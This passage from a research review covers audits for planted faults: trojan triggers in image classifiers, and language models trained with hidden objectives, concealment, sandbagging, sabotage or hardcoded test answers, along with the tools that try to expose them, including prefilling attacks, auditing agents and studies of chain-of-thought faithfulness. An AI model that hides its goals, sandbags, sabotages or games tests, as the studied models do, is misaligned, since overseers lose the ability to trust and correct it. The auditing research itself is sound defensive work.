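| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers counted 15 of the 20 guesses as right, including the wooden spoon and the flowerpot. This is strong evidence that feature synthesis and related methods can lead an expert to a trigger that nobody has named. The result is more impressive because these trojans were weak, working on only 18 to 40% of test images.

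The entrants still had some help. They knew there were four triggers and that all were natural objects, the type people had recognised most easily in the survey. They presumably also knew the target classes, since they had to submit a guess for each trojan and their methods start from a class.

Both entrants who found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, is a variant of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept, because it uses CLIP to turn words into directions in the network's activations. A language model supplied candidate words, and the method ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each word than an ordinary ImageNet network was. Yun's team used differences between the two networks' predictions to choose among its patches. No such comparison appears in the descriptions of the other three methods.

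This may be a coincidence, since there were only five entrants, but it has a plausible explanation. The class "punching bag" has natural associations, such as boxing gloves, which appear in both networks and cancel out when the two are compared. An engineer who has received a modified version of a public model could compare it with the original in the same way, but the comparison would hide any fault that was already in the original.

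Hieu Minh Nguyen's guess of boxing gloves was wrong under the rules, but the ImageNet classifier could well have learned from ordinary photographs to associate boxing gloves with punching bags. As in the slice discovery benchmarks, a tool gets no credit for reporting an association that wasn't planted.

### Style triggers remain unsolved

FEUD shows how a method can produce clear images that are wrong. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojans, explains FEUD's three steps. FEUD first synthesises a rough patch for the target class, with a penalty for resembling the class itself. An image-to-text model then describes the patch in a sentence. Finally, a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, redraws the patch using that sentence.

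This worked well when the sentence was right. FEUD described the clownfish patch as a clownfish in the water, and 92% of people recognised it, while 85% recognised the fork. Recognition of the four styles was 13% for jaguar, 5% for elephant skin, 27% for jellybeans and 5% for wood grain, an average equal to guessing.

FEUD described the elephant-skin trigger as a plate of food with bananas and the jaguar-fur trigger as a dog standing in the grass. The target classes of these trojans were ice cream and the vizsla, a breed of dog, so the descriptions may reflect the target class more than the trigger, despite the penalty. The last step then turns a wrong description into a more realistic picture, such as a clear banana, which an engineer might believe even though she would probably dismiss coloured noise.

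Reese and colleagues point out that FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches and that most other entrants also did badly on styles. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues leave open whether current methods fail to reconstruct styles or crowdworkers are unable to recognise them, and both could be true. A style changes the texture of the whole image, while most of these methods construct a patch or an object, and a patch of jellybean texture may look like any colourful surface. Heatmaps had a similar problem with blur.

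### Why multiple choice overstates discovery

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a share *k* of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess evenly among eight options, the share of correct answers is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 8

For this to equal 0.49, *k* must be 0.42. The best-known figure would then correspond to about 42% of people recognising the trigger.

Even this correction is too simple, because people don't guess evenly. With TABOR, 45% chose jellybeans correctly, although Casper and colleagues describe its images as essentially random noise. They suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other seven options. Uneven guessing can also lower a score. Nobody chose wood grain from the images of the CPPN class neuron, which would be almost impossible if 100 people had guessed evenly.

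A more basic problem is that the options include the answer. Someone who sees a reddish shape with dots may never think of a strawberry, but can pick it from a list. Participants therefore only have to confirm the trigger, not discover it, whereas an engineer auditing a real model has no list.

Results with SNAFUE suggest how much a list of options helps. In the survey, crowdworkers who saw its images chose the right natural object from a list 77% of the time. In the competition, Nguyen used the same method without a list and found one of four trojans. The comparison is rough because it involves one person's guesses about different and mostly weaker trojans. The other entrants found 14 of 16 without a list, so a list isn't always necessary. But they were specialists who could test their ideas on the network, while the crowdworkers saw only ten images per method.

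The survey also didn't measure false alarms. Every question concerned a class with a trojan, and "no trigger" wasn't among the answers. The network has 984 other classes, and feature synthesis would produce images for those too. The images for an ordinary class might show typical parts of the object, its usual surroundings, or something as seemingly unrelated as a fork is to a cicada. An engineer would have to find the 16 sets of images for classes with trojans among 1,000 sets, and neither the survey nor the competition tested whether anyone can.

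## Language models with planted hidden behaviours

Because a language model can write any text, its faults can vary more than those of an image classifier, which can only choose from a list of labels. A language model might, for example, flatter every user or invent citations. To test audits of language models, researchers plant such a behaviour and ask auditors to describe it in their own words. As in the tests of classifiers, the researchers don't tell the auditors what they planted.

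### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores responses roughly as people would. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses with a feature people don't value, the language model may learn to produce that feature, much as a classifier learns a shortcut.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a general version of this fault. They first trained a model on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places or film recommendations. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which the team took as evidence that they had planted the objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly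 score highly, not just a list of habits.

One of the supposed biases was that reward models give very low scores to responses that mention flaws in this kind of training. Pursuing the objective therefore required the model to hide it, and the team also trained the model to do so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, one of them in about 90 minutes. These three could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams mainly used prompts that got around the model's training to hide its objective, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that often correspond to a topic people can name.

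All four teams examined the same model, and each successful team had several tools, so three successes out of four can't be read as a recovery rate for any one tool. The fourth team may have failed because it lacked access or for some other reason. Searching the data was also unusually effective because the made-up documents described the biases explicitly, and a developer whose reward model has an unknown bias won't have such documents.

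### A copy that resists more tools

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They used the same documents, but for the later training they used a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. To train the rebuilt model to hide its objective, they had another language model write prompts that led it to reveal the objective, then trained it to prefer responses that did not. Afterwards, such prompts almost never worked, even when the model writing them had a description of the biases.

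Two tools that had worked on the original model also failed in the replication. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the model completes a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original study, the first tool revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Both rates were near zero in the replication.

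The team took only 100 samples with each tool, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. If the true rate were still 1.2%, a set of 100 samples would contain no revealing ones 30% of the time. The drop from 11.4% is too large to explain this way.

A sparse autoencoder gave a more promising result. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding decimals or by recommending a film. But in the original Llama model, this feature mainly responds to technical and scientific text. The researchers already knew the biases when they connected the feature to them, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know them. The replication also comes from Anthropic, the AI company that published the original study, so it is not an independent check.

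### Agents in place of teams

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces them with agents, which are language models that can call tools and choose their next step. One agent could chat with the hidden-objective model, search its training data and inspect its features. It found the objective in 13% of runs and often got stuck on an early idea. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

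A made-up calculation shows why the combining step matters. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one correct report about 75% of the time. But on average only one or two of the ten reports would be correct, and an engineer would have to work out which. The 42% may be optimistic, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent.

A second agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review many transcripts to find them. A third agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This result measures confirmation rather than discovery, because the researcher tells the agent what to look for.

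### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

One hidden objective is too few to compare tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, affect most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

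The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audits, every model has a standing instruction that identifies it as PRISM-4 but doesn't mention the behaviour.

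The models often revealed their behaviours when asked, so the team collected those answers and had a language model remove the admissions. The weaker of two kinds of training against confession used only the cleaned answers, as examples to imitate. The stronger kind also used the original answers, as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and the two kinds of training gives 56 models.

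In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents confessed on 51%. After the stronger version of the training, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

The team also checked that the planting had worked by running each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the unmodified Llama did. The benchmark includes smaller versions of the models, made from Qwen3-14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a new tool on seven of these, chosen by how clearly they showed their behaviour.

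### Success by tool and training method

The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A language model judges the audit successful if any of the ten captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits with each tool, 16 per model.

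| Extra tool | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | Continuations of many plain texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | Messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | Answers that start with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Petri | Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
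| Honesty steering | Answers produced after shifting the activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once. When the agent had to write these inputs itself, the same techniques scored 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

The results depend strongly on how the team trained the models. Among models trained on documents, automated text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool prompts the model for plain text, the format of the planted documents, so it may be recovering the documents more than the behaviour.

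The hardest models had learned their hidden behaviours from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing them. No tool raised the agent's success on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training, where they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. An engineer who doesn't know how her model learned a behaviour can't tell which of these results applies to it.

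The tools also differ in which behaviours they find, which the averages don't show. With ordinary chat, the agent recognised an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it recognised the first in 37 audits and the second in 41.

Some tools can find a context that the auditor would not think to try. The agent rarely discovered through ordinary chat that a model gave Anthropic's researchers special treatment. When the automated tool had the model write user messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. As in feature synthesis for images, the trigger comes from the model itself.

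### Ten guesses and a judge

Scoring a free-text guess is harder than comparing pixels or counting images in a slice. One AuditBench model becomes much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Agents that saw this described it as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and their audits failed. A more lenient judge might have accepted the answer, since growing enthusiasm and sycophancy overlap. The success rate therefore depends on how precise a description the judge requires.

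Allowing ten predictions per audit also makes success easier. An agent that always listed flattery, self-promotion and other common complaints about chatbots would sometimes be right without examining the model. A benchmark could show how much the investigation contributes by comparing the results with ten guesses from an agent that has no access to the model.

The benchmark doesn't give a false alarm rate. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong predictions don't count against the agent if the tenth is right. Some predictions scored as wrong may be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove faults that the original Llama model already had. SpotCheck avoided this problem by using computer-generated drawings, but there is no comparable way to list all the behaviours of a language model.

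The tools also had some help, because the team tuned them on 12 models whose hidden behaviours it already knew. Those models covered six of the 14 behaviours. They had only the weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why some tools did so much worse on the models with the stronger training.

### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent. They measured the evidence separately from the agent's performance, using two tests. In one, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten predictions. In the other, a judge who knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The second test is much easier than an audit, so part of the gap is the difference between confirming a known behaviour and discovering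 an unknown one.

The agents also used the tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where they had the manual version of text completion, they never called it. Agents with the manual version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the automated version reliably brought out in document-trained models.

Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model directly only about a third as often as agents without extra tools, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Many of Petri's standard scenarios are about sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated these.

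Sometimes an agent had the right clue but failed to use it. One model writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never tested for hardcoding. Similarly, students who looked at slices could see what the photographs had in common but not why the model failed on them.

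Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Their results depend on both the tool and the particular agent using it, so a better agent could also change how the tools rank.

### How much the auditor knows

Smaller tests show how much a hint about the answer can help. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One kind of model gives clues about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction, and a third answers as if the user were of a particular gender. The auditor, again a language model, is told what kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word and five at the instruction. For the gender, it chooses between two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

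The most effective methods were starting the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is:", and having it write the user's side of the conversation. Tools that read the model's internals also helped, but less. This ranking may change. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The method matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of three hidden-behaviour tasks.

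These tasks are closer to confirmation than AuditBench's are. An engineer who already knows that her model has a secret about the user's gender has made most of the discovery, even if she doesn't know which gender it is.

### Decoys and models that don't hide

Most of these tests include no benign models. An exception is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained benign models with odd habits, such as using many double negatives. A blind team then had to decide which of five models were sandbagging.

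Even with 160 person-hours, the blind team judged most of the models wrongly. It missed a sandbagging model and raised false alarms about benign ones, partly because the benign models' odd habits looked suspicious. When the team could also train the models, it did only slightly better. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some benign models, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

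Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Each study had only five models, and the behaviours and auditors differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results is due to concealment or decoys.

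The tests on classifiers have no real equivalent of concealment. A classifier that relies on a hospital tag does not explain its decisions and has not been trained to hide its use of the tag. AuditBench's success rates partly measure how well a tool gets around one particular kind of concealment training. A fault that arises naturally may involve no such training, or it may be better hidden.

### Testing a suspicion by training the model

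Kane and colleagues propose a tool that does not rely on the model's answers to questions about itself. The engineer chooses a behaviour she suspects and collects blatant examples of it. She trains a copy of the model on them for a short time, but updates only a random fraction *p* of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. She trains another copy with all parameters free to change. A language model then scores how strongly each copy shows the behaviour in new answers, and she calculates

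*R* = score after updating a fraction *p* / score after updating all parameters

If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, a small fraction should be enough to make it appear everywhere, and *R* will be close to 1. If the behaviour is new to the model, *R* should stay low.

The team first trained five models to misbehave only when told in the prompt that nobody would review the answer, and five matching models that never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two groups. The new method separated all five pairs when 5% of parameters were free to change. It also separated the seven selected AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the method used examples that dismissed companies' internal safety checks.

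One test used a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At *p* = 5%, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

Like concept activation, this method tests only what the user has thought of, but it doesn't require an example of the trigger. The user also has to choose *p*. Most of the small test models were easiest to tell from their counterparts at 3 to 10%, one pair at 10 to 50%, and the AuditBench models at 10 to 20%. With too few parameters the model learns nothing, and with too many every model learns the behaviour. The user therefore has to try several values of *p*, and to compare the result with another model or behaviour to judge whether *R* is high. Kane and colleagues did not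 compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Hints in the prompt and the written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning mentioned every shortcut the model used, an engineer could find them by reading it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting hints, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option, in the prompts of multiple-choice questions.

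The test has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to that option.
4. They calculate the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The third step resembles the spurious score because it checks that the model relied on the cue before it scores the explanation. The rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the reasoning acknowledges that hint. It was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

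*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. According to a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict it well.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge had a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed. If a discovery tool's measured recovery rate can nearly double for such reasons, it is hard to rely on the tool to find a cue of unknown form.

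### Two ways to judge the same reasoning

Young also scored the cases with a second procedure, which first looks for keywords such as "professor" and sends only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two procedures for the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt.

| Hint | Claude judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
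| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from a restricted database | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search and the Claude judge disagree most when the hint is a professor's opinion. The keyword search counts any mention of a professor, while the Claude judge assesses whether the reasoning depends on the hint. They can therefore classify a response differently if the model mentions the professor's opinion but argues for the same answer on other grounds.

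Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, calculated how far the judges agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for the professor hint was 0.06. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the keyword procedure and seventh under the Claude judge.

The more lenient rule has some merit for discovery, because an engineer who reads about a professor in the reasoning can test whether the professor matters, even if the model presents the remark as irrelevant. But she needs to see the reasoning. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

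### Crediting only what the hint caused

An answer may also switch to the hinted option by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. A monitor, which can be another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether a planted intervention explains the result. The score is

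min(share of successes the monitor attributes to the intervention / minimum share of successes the intervention caused, 1)

Suppose a model succeeds on a task 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. At least 60 of every 80 successes with the hint, or 75%, are due to it. If the monitor attributes 60% of the successes to the hint, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. This correction is sensible, but a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would score 1, so false alarms need a separate count.

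The judges in Young's study also knew which hint they were looking for, whereas an engineer reading thousands of pages of reasoning would have to notice an unfamiliar cue and recognise that it mattered. She could, however, see this kind of hint in the prompt. A shortcut that a model learned during training may not be spelled out in the prompt, and these results do not show how often written reasoning would reveal such a shortcut.

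A model's activations can help reveal reliance on a hint that its text doesn't show. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations to detect this reliance, and found that access to activations improved detection. Detection carried over to a different dataset for mathematics but not for question answering. Probes also need known examples of reliance to learn from, as did the second classifier in Cardozo and colleagues' test of heatmaps.

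Researchers can detect misleading reasoning without planting a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) did this on standard benchmarks by looking for inconsistencies. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the facts may have determined the answers. But researchers can't tell from the contradiction what that was, and without a planted cue, they have no known answer to check a guess against.
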